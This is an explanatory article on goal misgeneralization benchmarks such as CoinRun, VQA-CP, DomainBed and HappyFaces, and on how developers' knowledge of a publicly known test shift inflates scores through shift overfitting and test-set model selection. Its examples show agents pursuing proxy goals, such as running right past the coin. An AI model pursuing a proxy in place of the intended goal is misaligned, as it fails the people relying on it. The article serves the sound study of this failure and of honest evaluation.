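# Distribution-Shift Safety Benchmarks When the Shift Is Publicly Known

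## What misgeneralization benchmarks measure and what it means for the shift to be known

A distribution shift is any difference between the data or experience a machine-learning system is trained on and what it encounters in use. For example, a diagnostic program trained on one hospital's scans may be used on another's, or a robot trained in a simulator may be used on a real floor. Some systems stop doing anything useful under such a shift. Others stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, because they learned a proxy, meaning a feature or goal that matched the intended one in the training data but no longer does after the shift. AI safety researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralization*.

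A misgeneralization benchmark is a repeatable test for misgeneralization. Its designers fix a training condition and a shifted test condition, and they score whether the system followed the intended goal or the proxy. After publication, everyone knows how the test differs from the training. Developers can then build a method for that one difference, so a high score no longer shows that the method would handle a different one. How much less informative the score becomes depends on exactly what the developers know, and this is easiest to work out in a small video game.

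### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well game-playing agents handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Because the coin is always at the far right, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same behaviour.

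Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an experiment around that coincidence. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay beside the wall at the right end of the level. Without further training, they then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay in a random accessible spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

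Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes separately, because low reward alone doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that dies at the first obstacle. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and they measured this on the training levels. They recorded goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin on a shifted level but still reached the end. In an example from their conference slides, they corrupted the agent's view of the game by changing the contrast, and this caused a capability failure.

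An agent running to the right will also hit some coins by accident, and the experimenters estimated how many by making the coin invisible. This correction matters because accidental hits can account for most of an agent's score. In a later retraining on the same set-up, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of shifted levels, while a script choosing at random among rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) replicated the experiment with ten training runs and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. The original agent misgeneralized somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that it "ignores the coin".

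The agent's behaviour on ordinary levels fits two proxies, "move right" and "go to the end wall". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". The training algorithm also contains a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values across 950 images. One training run had thus produced different proxies in two parts of the same system, so a designer who infers the proxy from behaviour alone can easily name the wrong one.

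The repair required only a small change to the training levels. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. In the DeepMind replication, scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But both repairs depend on someone knowing to vary the coin's position.

### The definition

The intended reward function, R, assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets low R after the shift because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards moving right. On the training levels, the same behaviour gets the maximum reward under both, so the training reward cannot distinguish them.

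The words "appears to optimize" need a test. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One explanation is that some goal produced it; the other is that a fixed, unoptimized rule for reacting to observations did, which they call a device. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by a prior η:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

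P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and P_agent exceeds P_device on average over its test trajectories. In a grid world small enough for the calculation, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. One that had memorized a single path and otherwise moved at random scored 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so the low-reward condition is needed to distinguish good generalization from bad. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down. Their CoinRun result uses a simpler count of outcomes.

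They also name two conditions that are necessary for the failure, though neither guarantees it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with R in training but diverge from it at test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) expresses the proxy condition as proportions. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels distinguish the goal from the proxy, and the worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

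Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that light tuning would bring out that capability. They do not assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything. In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which the computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, by asking the user for the missing values and then answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. This behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", which was as consistent with the ten examples as the intended goal.

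The idea comes from these experiments, but they provide little evidence about present AI systems. The CoinRun agents were small image-processing networks, Gopher dates from 2021, and Shah and colleagues warn that many of their examples were designed to show the failure and so give little information about how common it is. More recent work still relies largely on constructed cases. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to behave as an even mixture of two characters, one of which answered only questions labelled A and the other only questions labelled B. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with the B label fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, since only the label differed.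 Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues consider the science of generalization for frontier systems to be still in its infancy.

### The inference from one shift to others

Collecting a cartoon coin has no value in itself. Designers build such a benchmark to support the inference that a method that keeps a system on the intended goal under this shift will also do so under shifts nobody foresaw. Unforeseen shifts matter most because developers can train for the ones they foresee, as the 2% result shows. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that someone must anticipate all the relevant variety before deployment, and they note that many conditions stay fixed throughout any training period, for instance the absence of a pandemic.

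The inference holds only if the developer did not know the test shift. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) describes out-of-distribution benchmarks as meant to simulate an unknown test distribution, and a method that relies on the known construction of the test defeats that purpose. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Suppose an engineer reads that the coin will move and writes a rule for displaced coins. The system can pass the system-centric test because it has never seen a displaced coin, but its success comes partly from the engineer's foresight. Chollet makes a similar criticism of the original CoinRun, whose unseen levels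 are only new samples from a known distribution.

Passing a benchmark is weaker evidence that a method is general if its developers knew the shift, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, one method in ten is general, meaning it keeps systems on the intended goal under most shifts, and general methods pass any given test 90% of the time. If developers don't know the shift, the other, narrow methods pass by luck 10% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that a method is general from 10% to 50%. If developers do know the shift, narrow methods pass perhaps 80% of the time, and a pass raises that probability only to 11%.

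A method built with knowledge of the shift may still be general, but its score cannot show this. Passing without that knowledge is not conclusive either, because it is a single observation about a single shift, and its value depends on whether behaviour under one shift predicts behaviour under another. Some evidence suggests that it can. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations outside their training. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted, 89.73% of the time, which object an agent would choose more often in the held-out pairs, so preferences outside training were fairly coherent. However, the combinations all belonged to one narrow type of test, and nobody had tuned the agents to do well on it.

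### Three things a developer can know

"The shift is known" can mean that developers know the test items, the test distribution or the construction rule. In CoinRun, the items are the specific test levels, including the coin's exact position in each. The distribution is how often different level features occur, and a developer who knows it can generate any number of similar levels without seeing the official ones. The construction rule is how the designers linked features in training and separated them at test. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level in training but can be anywhere at test.

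A benchmark's designers can disclose one of the rule, the distribution and the levels while withholding another. If a paper describes the rule but withholds the levels, developers still learn which proxy to suppress, which is all they need for many methods. Leaked levels can be memorized, and with enough of them a patient developer can also work out the distribution and the rule. Generating levels from new seeds protects only the levels themselves. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues published the code for their modified environments along with the paper, and later researchers tested methods on exactly this shift. This is a public shift, meaning that developers know how it was constructed. With a sealed shift, the designers withhold the construction until scoring is over.

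### Sample overfitting and shift overfitting

Developers who know the test items can adapt a method to them and inflate its score. This inflation, called *sample overfitting*, disappears on fresh items from the same test distribution. Developers who know how the test differs from training can adapt the method to that difference. This also inflates the score, but *shift overfitting* persists on fresh items and disappears only when the shift changes.

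In a hypothetical CoinRun example, developers know that the coin will move, so they train their agent to head for anything small and yellow, wherever it is, and choose among versions by their scores on the 2,000 published test levels. An evaluator then runs their method and an ordinary agent that nobody adapted to any test on 2,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. Finally, the evaluator changes the shift by making the coin red and placing a yellow gem elsewhere in the level.

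| Test | Ordinary agent | Adapted method |
|---|---|---|
| Published levels, coin moved | 56% | 92% |
| Fresh levels, coin moved | 56% | 88% |
| Fresh levels, red coin and yellow gem | 55% | 57% |

The 4 points that the method loses on fresh levels are sample overfitting, and with 2,000 levels in each test, the drop is too large to be chance. The method still beats the ordinary agent by 32 points on fresh levels, but its lead shrinks to 2 under the changed shift, so an evaluator who tested only fresh levels would wrongly conclude that the method is sound. The table includes the ordinary agent because the new shift may also be harder, and the agent's 1-point loss roughly estimates that effect. About 30 of the 31 points that the method loses under the changed shift are therefore shift overfitting.

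The red coin is less contrived than it may seem. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. But what counts as changing the shift is a matter of judgement. If the evaluator had only confined the coin to the left half of the level, the test distribution would have changed but the construction rule would not, and the method that heads for yellow things would probably have kept most of its 88%.

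## How knowledge of the test shift gets into methods

Knowledge of a shift can shape a method even if nobody writes a rule for that shift. The best-documented case is VQA-CP, a benchmark for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about photographs. Models usually choose from a fixed list of more than a thousand answers. In the standard datasets, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" is yes, so a model can score well while making little use of the image. The proxy is the most common answer to questions with the same opening words.

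### How VQA-CP separates training from test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP to make that proxy fail. They pooled the training and validation questions of an existing dataset and divided them again. They first grouped questions that shared both a question type (an opening such as "What color is the") and an answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" fall into the same group if both answers are white. A greedy algorithm then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. It chose the groups so that nearly all the words in test questions and answers also occur somewhere in training, and it stopped filling the test set at about a third of the data. The second version, VQA-CP v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

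In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test. Existing models did much worse on the new split. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 59.71% on the ordinary split of VQA v2 and 36.33% on VQA-CP v2. Always giving the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.06% on the ordinary split and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The last score would have been zero if the human annotators had always agreed on the answers.

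If the procedure puts the "yes" group for a yes/no question opening into training, the test contains mostly "no" for that opening. More generally, answers that are common in training for a question type tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. Anyone who reads how the benchmark was made can work this out.

### Three practices

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues reviewed 11 methods evaluated on VQA-CP, including three by members of their own team, and found three common practices that undermine the benchmark.

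Most of the methods were designed around the known construction. A typical one trains a second model on the question alone and penalizes the main model for relying on the same information. Another uses the question-type labels that the benchmark's designers used to make the split. A technique called unshuffling can work with many features, but its test accuracy was highest when it used the question's opening words. Teney and colleagues expect that many of these methods would fail or need considerable rework if the bias came from somewhere else, such as the images.

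Almost all the methods also used the test set for model selection (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). Some developers gave VQA-CP's lack of an official validation set as their reason. This practice can bring in knowledge of the shift even when nobody intends to exploit it. A developer who has never thought about inverse frequencies may try 50 settings and keep the one with the best test score, which may happen to reverse the training answers. The danger is greater than with an ordinary test set because the settings that work best under the shift probably differ a lot from those that work best on the training distribution.

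Third, developers usually checked in-domain performance after retraining their method on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP v2 comes. Their in-domain and out-of-distribution results therefore came from two different models, one trained on each dataset.

Teney and colleagues describe the problem formally. A visual question answering model normally approximates P(A | Q, V), the probability of an answer A given the question Q and the visual features V. They add two variables, the question type T and the split S, which records whether an item is in the training set or the test set. When a dataset is split at random, S is unrelated to the answer. In VQA-CP, S depends on T and A, and many methods in effect learn P(A | Q, V, T, S) instead. Because T is just the opening of the question, it adds nothing by itself, and the advantage comes from combining it with S. Bayes' rule shows how:

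P(A | Q, V, T, S = test) ∝ P(A | Q, V) · P(S = test | A, T)

The first factor is what a model should learn. The second is the share of items with that type and answer that went into the test set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph makes "yes" 70% likely, but the test set contains only 10% of the "yes" items of that type and 90% of the "no" items. Multiplying the factors gives 0.07 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no", so the probability of "yes" falls to 21% and the best guess for the same photograph changes to "no". Outside the benchmark there is no such split, so the correction only makes predictions worse.

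### High scores without visual reasoning

To find out how much this knowledge helps, Teney and colleagues built several methods that they describe as having no practical use. One counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, then draws answers at random in those proportions. A variant inverts the proportions, so an answer nine times as common as another in training is drawn one-ninth as often. This variant uses only the opening words of the question and never the image. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on questions whose answer is a number, while the best published figures in their comparison were 72.78% and 31.12%. On the remaining questions, which the benchmark calls "other", the variant scored 0.02%, because they have too many plausible answers for guessing to work.

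Another method takes a standard trained model and discards the answer it ranks first. This raised yes/no accuracy on the test from 42.98% to 82.44% but lowered in-domain accuracy from 79.45% to 44.12%. Reversing every yes and no would have raised test accuracy only to about 57%. Part of the increase probably comes from early stopping, because the experimenters reported each model at the point in training where its test accuracy was highest, a practice they were themselves criticizing.

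Their most realistic method, the random-image regularizer, resembles the published ones. It pairs each training question with both the right photograph and a random one, and penalizes the model for favouring the correct answer when given the random one. With the penalty strength λ set to 12, the method scored 55.37% over all test questions, above the best published result of 52.01%, but its in-domain accuracy was 54.24%, compared with 64.73% for the same model without the penalty.

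The experimenters could see the losses on in-domain data only because they held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set. The table compares testing on these held-out questions with the usual check, for yes/no questions only.

| Method | VQA-CP test | In-domain, same model | In-domain, retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25.87% | 70.10% | 65.55% |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.25% | 55.36% | 64.11% |
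| Standard model | 42.98% | 79.45% | 77.66% |
| Standard model, top answer masked | 82.44% | 44.12% | 48.22% |
| Standard model, random-image regularizer (λ = 12) | 83.89% | 64.22% | 76.53% |

VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that lead to different answers, so yes and no are about equally common and inverting their frequencies changes little. After retraining on VQA v2, inverted guessing therefore scores only 1 point below ordinary guessing, whereas the held-out questions show a loss of 15 points. The random-image regularizer also loses about 1 point after retraining and 15 on the held-out questions. Masking the top answer loses 29 points even after retraining, because it overrides the model's first choice however balanced the training answers are. Retraining thus hides the damage only when a method's effect depends on unbalanced training data.

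Some of the published progress was real. Teney and colleagues found that, on "other" questions alone, unshuffling raised test accuracy from 43.33% to 48.06% and lowered in-domain accuracy by less than a point. But most developers had tuned their methods for the overall score, which yes/no and number questions can easily inflate.

They therefore recommend that developers evaluate the same model on in-domain and shifted data, and focus on the "other" questions. They also recommend tuning the baselines as carefully as the new method, checking that a penalty's effect grows with its weight, and averaging small gains over several training runs. For future benchmarks, they suggest shifts of several types and strengths, reports that give more than a single overall number, and pairs of questions or images with small differences that should change the answer.

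### Testing the same methods under other shifts

All the reviewers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS recommended accepting the study, with some reservations. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked for measures of statistical significance and wrote that the work was "a couple of years late". Another noted that the random-image regularizer hurts in-domain accuracy, which is largely the study's own point. The meta-reviewer expected a narrow audience. Two reviewers raised the most substantial reservation by asking whether other datasets had the same problem, since the experiments covered only VQA-CP. The experiments also left open whether the published methods would help against other biases in the same task.

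Two later studies tested that. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training data for simple rules, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. They then selected 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer, such as one about a soccer field with a racket in view. Six of the seven methods they tested had gained between 4 and 19 points on VQA-CP. On these natural counterexamples, the seven methods changed the underlying model's accuracy by between −1.66 and +0.50 points.

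In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine shifted test sets, each containing answers that are rare given some cue, such as a keyword in the question or an object in the image. A method called LMH raised its underlying model's accuracy from 41.57% to 52.01% on VQA-CP but lowered its average over the nine sets from 46.80% to 45.85%. Even on the set that uses the same cue as VQA-CP, the question type, LMH gained less than a point. This suggests that most of its original gain came from the artificial inversion in VQA-CP, and little from a general resistance to guessing from the question.

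Neither comparison completely isolates shift overfitting, because both studies trained the methods on data with a more natural balance of answers than VQA-CP has, so there was less bias to correct. The results still count against using a VQA-CP score as evidence of general robustness.

Si and colleagues also varied the data used for model selection and found that it determined whether a method called SSL appeared to help. SSL had gained 16 points on VQA-CP. On the nine sets, it beat its underlying model by 0.24 points when they selected models on the test data, but did 1.18 points worse than that model when they selected on in-domain data.

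### Choosing a model without knowing the test domain

Model selection is hard under any shift, because the data that would show which settings work best is the data that developers are not supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this in domain generalization, where a system trains on several domains and faces a new one in the test. In one standard dataset, for instance, it may learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches. They released DomainBed, a testbed that initially had nine algorithms, seven datasets and three selection rules:

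- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain and picks the model that does best on the pooled remainder. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation removes each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the missing one. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains with them on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains come from a common distribution of domains.
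- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the model that does best on held-back data from the test domain. DomainBed allows 20 queries per algorithm, one for each choice of settings, and no early stopping.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider oracle selection invalid for benchmarking, although it can be useful for studying an unfinished algorithm. They recommend that researchers who use it label their results clearly and limit access to the test domain. They also argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete, since choosing settings requires an assumption about the shift.

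"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that, across 45,900 trained networks, no algorithm beat empirical risk minimization by more than one point on average under any of three model-selection rules. This baseline minimizes the average error over all the training data. The paper does not rule out better algorithms, and it attributes the baseline's strength partly to a larger network and heavier data augmentation than earlier comparisons had used.

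The averages hide a large effect of the selection method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization, an algorithm designed for such changes, scored 51.8% with training-domain validation, about the same as the baseline's 52.0%. With oracle selection, it scored 70.2% and the baseline scored 58.5%. The algorithm's advantage of almost 12 points therefore appeared only when researchers used knowledge of the test domain to choose settings.

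The effect is usually smaller on more natural shifts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that oracle selection raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points on two large image datasets. The gain shrank by 35% to 79% when a single choice of settings had to serve three test domains at once. Settings that suit one shift often don't suit another, so using several shifts limits what a developer can gain by tuning on the test.

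Later comparisons have found similar results for the plain baseline, empirical risk minimization. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative training objectives on recordings from phone sensors, and none beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. The strongest averaged 0.8 points above it, though it gained about 2 points on two networks.

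Better selection rules have also been hard to find, and theory suggests why. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that if the test domain can be anything, no rule that uses only the training domains always picks the most accurate checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training). If two checkpoints disagree about even one input, each is more accurate than the other on some possible test domain. A rule can still work well for particular kinds of shift. The paper's own rule improved how well the models' stated probabilities matched the outcomes on two new benchmarks, but its average accuracy gain of 0.21 points could have been chance.

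A selection rule that never uses test data may still reflect knowledge of the test, because its inventor may have designed it after seeing results on the same benchmark. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, avoided this by developing a rule on two image benchmarks, with full access to their test results, and fixing it before trying two others. The rule combined the first two of DomainBed's approaches. On the new benchmarks, it gained an average of 0.097 points over ordinary training-domain validation (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), doing better on 5 test domains and worse on 9. The rule looked promising on the first two benchmarks but did not reliably improve results on the new ones, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

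Published papers differ on whether to select models using test-domain data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses no test-domain data for training, tuning or selection in its DomainBed experiments, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses oracle selection. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results under both approaches and calls oracle selection "more realistic", on the grounds that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on some data from its new setting. This argument applies to a hospital that can label some of its own scans, but not to an unforeseen shift, because nobody can collect data for it in advance.

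Researchers can also use the leave-one-out idea for the final evaluation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies it to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, training each on all but one of a collection of datasets and testing it on the one left out. This prevents the classifier from learning the quirks of the test dataset directly, but the classifier's developers can still know every dataset in the collection.

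### The routes into a method

Knowledge of the test shift can enter at six points in the development and publication of a method:

- Architecture: Agrawal and colleagues introduced their own model, GVQA, together with VQA-CP. It removes the opening words of the question before the component that examines the image receives it, which blocks the very proxy that the benchmark tests. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for the model on which they based it. On the ordinary split it scored 48.24%, compared with 52.02%.

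- Loss: Developers can add a penalty for the proxy they expect to fail. LPF, another method for VQA-CP, reduces how much a model learns from the most common kinds of training example. In the tests by Si and colleagues, a stronger setting raised its VQA-CP score from 52.07% to 55.67% but lowered its average on the nine other shifts from 45.03% to 43.31%.

- Added data: Some VQA-CP methods trained on extra annotations that marked where people had looked in an image. These covered only some of the questions, and Teney and colleagues noticed that the answers to those questions were distributed more like the test set than the full training set was. Pretraining can also bring in test-like data. Yu and colleagues found that on one dataset a network pretrained on labelled photographs did better on new domains when they trained only its last layer (67.9%) than when they trained all of it (65.5%),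 so much of its success came from the pretraining. For an image-corruption benchmark, developers can add similar corruptions to the training images. More varied additions may help more broadly: in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), training two vision-language models on many kinds of misleading correlation improved their accuracy on kinds they had not met, though they became less accurate on ordinary images.

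- Hyperparameters: These are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the weight of a penalty. Developers can tune them on the test set directly, or use earlier test results to narrow the range that an apparently fair search will cover. Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed's standard procedure leaves room for this.

- Early stopping: Random guessing can beat a trained model on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, and Teney and colleagues note that a model may therefore score best before training or soon after it begins. A developer who stops at the highest test score may be choosing a model that has learned less about images.

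- Selection of results to publish: Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, so a team that tries several can report the ones that favour its method. Selection also happens across a whole field if methods with high scores are easier to publish. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) even calls benchmarking domain generalization "contradictory", because researchers return to the same supposedly unseen test domains again and again.

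## Methods aimed at the known shift in CoinRun and HappyFaces

The image benchmark HappyFaces and the version of CoinRun with a displaced coin each test a single shift that was public from the start. The company Aligned AI built methods for both. Unlike most of the VQA-CP methods, these train on samples of the shifted data, though without labels or rewards.

### The ACE agent on CoinRun

Aligned AI, a startup in Oxford, tested its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on the displaced coin and published the results in 2023 in *CoinRun*. "Concept extrapolation" is its term for taking a concept learned in training and extending it safely to new situations. The agent went through five steps:

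1. It trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and gathered examples of situations that brought a reward and situations that did not.
2. It explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared these images with the examples from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, the other to getting the coin.
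4. A human looked at two images, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the real goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on shifted levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human's choice and pursued the average of the two candidates. Aligned AI compared both versions with a standard agent trained only on ordinary levels and with a script that chose at random among rightward moves.

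| Agent | Shifted levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human's choice | 71.70% |

Aligned AI tested the agents on 50,000 levels, so the random choice of levels could change these figures by only a few tenths of a point. However, it reported one score per agent, and the results would probably vary more between training runs. The company calls the result a more than four-fold improvement because ACE beat the random script by 16.20 points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63. ACE scored 12.57 points higher than the standard agent, and half of that gain remained without the human's choice.

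The ACE agent's behaviour suggests that it was pursuing the coin. On one level it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. ACE still missed the coin on 28% of levels. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Aligned AI did not separate deaths from misgeneralization, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from pursuing the wrong goal.

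### What the agent was given

Aligned AI emphasizes that the agent got no reward information on the shifted levels. It did get other information about the shift:

- It saw images from 50 levels with the same kind of displacement as the test levels, and then practised on such levels for 100,000 time steps.
- It worked with two candidate goals, which is exactly how many the CoinRun shift calls for. Because the algorithm was proprietary, readers could not tell whether ACE found that number or its developers set it.
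- A human who knew that the coin was the goal chose between the candidates.
- Its exploration policy, moving mainly right, suited a game in which every level starts at the left.

The developers also knew the shift throughout, and they did not report how they chose ACE's settings.

A developer who can edit the training levels has a much easier repair than ACE, since placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduces the failure. Minimax-regret training, which favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve, also needs a level generator that can move the goal. ACE can still be useful in the case it is meant for, where nobody can supply rewarded examples of the new situation but unlabelled ones turn up in use. It doesn't cover the first encounter with a new situation. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported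 that Stuart Armstrong, the company's chief technology officer, saw good progress with half as many levels and wanted to bring the number down to zero.

The 59% score belongs to an ordinary agent with no protection against misgeneralization, although Kahn's article in *Fortune* also called it the best that earlier AI software could manage. ACE's margin over that agent therefore doesn't measure its advantage over rival methods.

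### Why one shift cannot show generality

The 12.57-point gain may reflect a general ability to find alternative goals, or a fit to this game and this displacement. Either could produce the same CoinRun score, so distinguishing them requires a test under a different shift.

Suitable tests already existed, such as the maze with the yellow gem and the red line that Langosco and colleagues had used. But ACE was proprietary, with a patent pending, and only Aligned AI could run it on them. Secrecy alone doesn't make a result worthless, because evaluators who can run a method can test it on new shifts without seeing how it works.

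The company says that "generalisation in one test environment is a good start," but also that ACE should solve many other misgeneralization tests and could scale to a full solution. A single environment is very weak evidence for those larger claims. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the CoinRun result.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent facing the same shift ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but methods that relied on its internal state triggered requests only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the standard agent has no concept of a coin to extrapolate from, and a method like ACE may need examples of displaced coins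 before it can propose the coin as a goal.

### HappyFaces

Aligned AI released HappyFaces in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image is a photograph of a face, smiling or not, overlaid with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD". In the labelled training set, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others, so the labels fit two tasks equally well, reading the expression and reading the word. An ordinary classifier may well learn to read the word, which is more prominent.

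Either answer could be right, since a developer might have wanted a text reader. HappyFaces therefore requires both classifiers, on the assumption that a human can later say which one was intended. To separate the two features, a method may use a second, unlabeled set of images that includes conflicting ones, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The proportion of conflicting images is the *mix rate*, and a low mix rate makes the task harder because fewer images distinguish the features.

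Aligned AI set two measures of success. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The other is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1. The validation set contains equal numbers of the four combinations of face and word. Scores below 0.75 mean little because two classifiers that both read the text perfectly would get every word and half the expressions right, for an average of 75%.

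The company's own method, then unpublished, reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the scored range. One of its two variants was tuned for low mix rates. The comparison method, DivDis, works best near 50%, well outside that range. Testing low mix rates is reasonable, but the same company chose the range, tuned a method for it and reported the record.

Aligned AI also held back a test set similar in composition to the validation set. This protects against sample overfitting but not against shift overfitting, because the hidden images are publicly known to show the same two features in the same four combinations.

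### Assumptions about the mix rate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis for data that several rules explain equally well. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, and each pair of heads incurs a penalty when their predictions on the unlabelled data are statistically related. For heads i and j with predictions ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ, the penalty is their mutual information:

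L(i, j) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) )

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. A head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature, so Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement. After training, DivDis uses a few labels from the new data to choose which head to keep. On tasks where the proxy fitted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 such labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

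The penalty assumes a shift that makes word and expression independent in the unlabelled HappyFaces images. This holds if all four combinations are equally common, so that half the images conflict, and the correct pair of classifiers then incurs no penalty. At a mix rate of 10%, the word predicts the expression 90% of the time, so the correct pair incurs a penalty and training pushes the heads away from it.

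Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains each new model to disagree with the earlier ones. They used images that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, and varied how often the two features conflicted in the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the features conflicted half the time, and D-BAT did best when they always conflicted. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from its best setting. Training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

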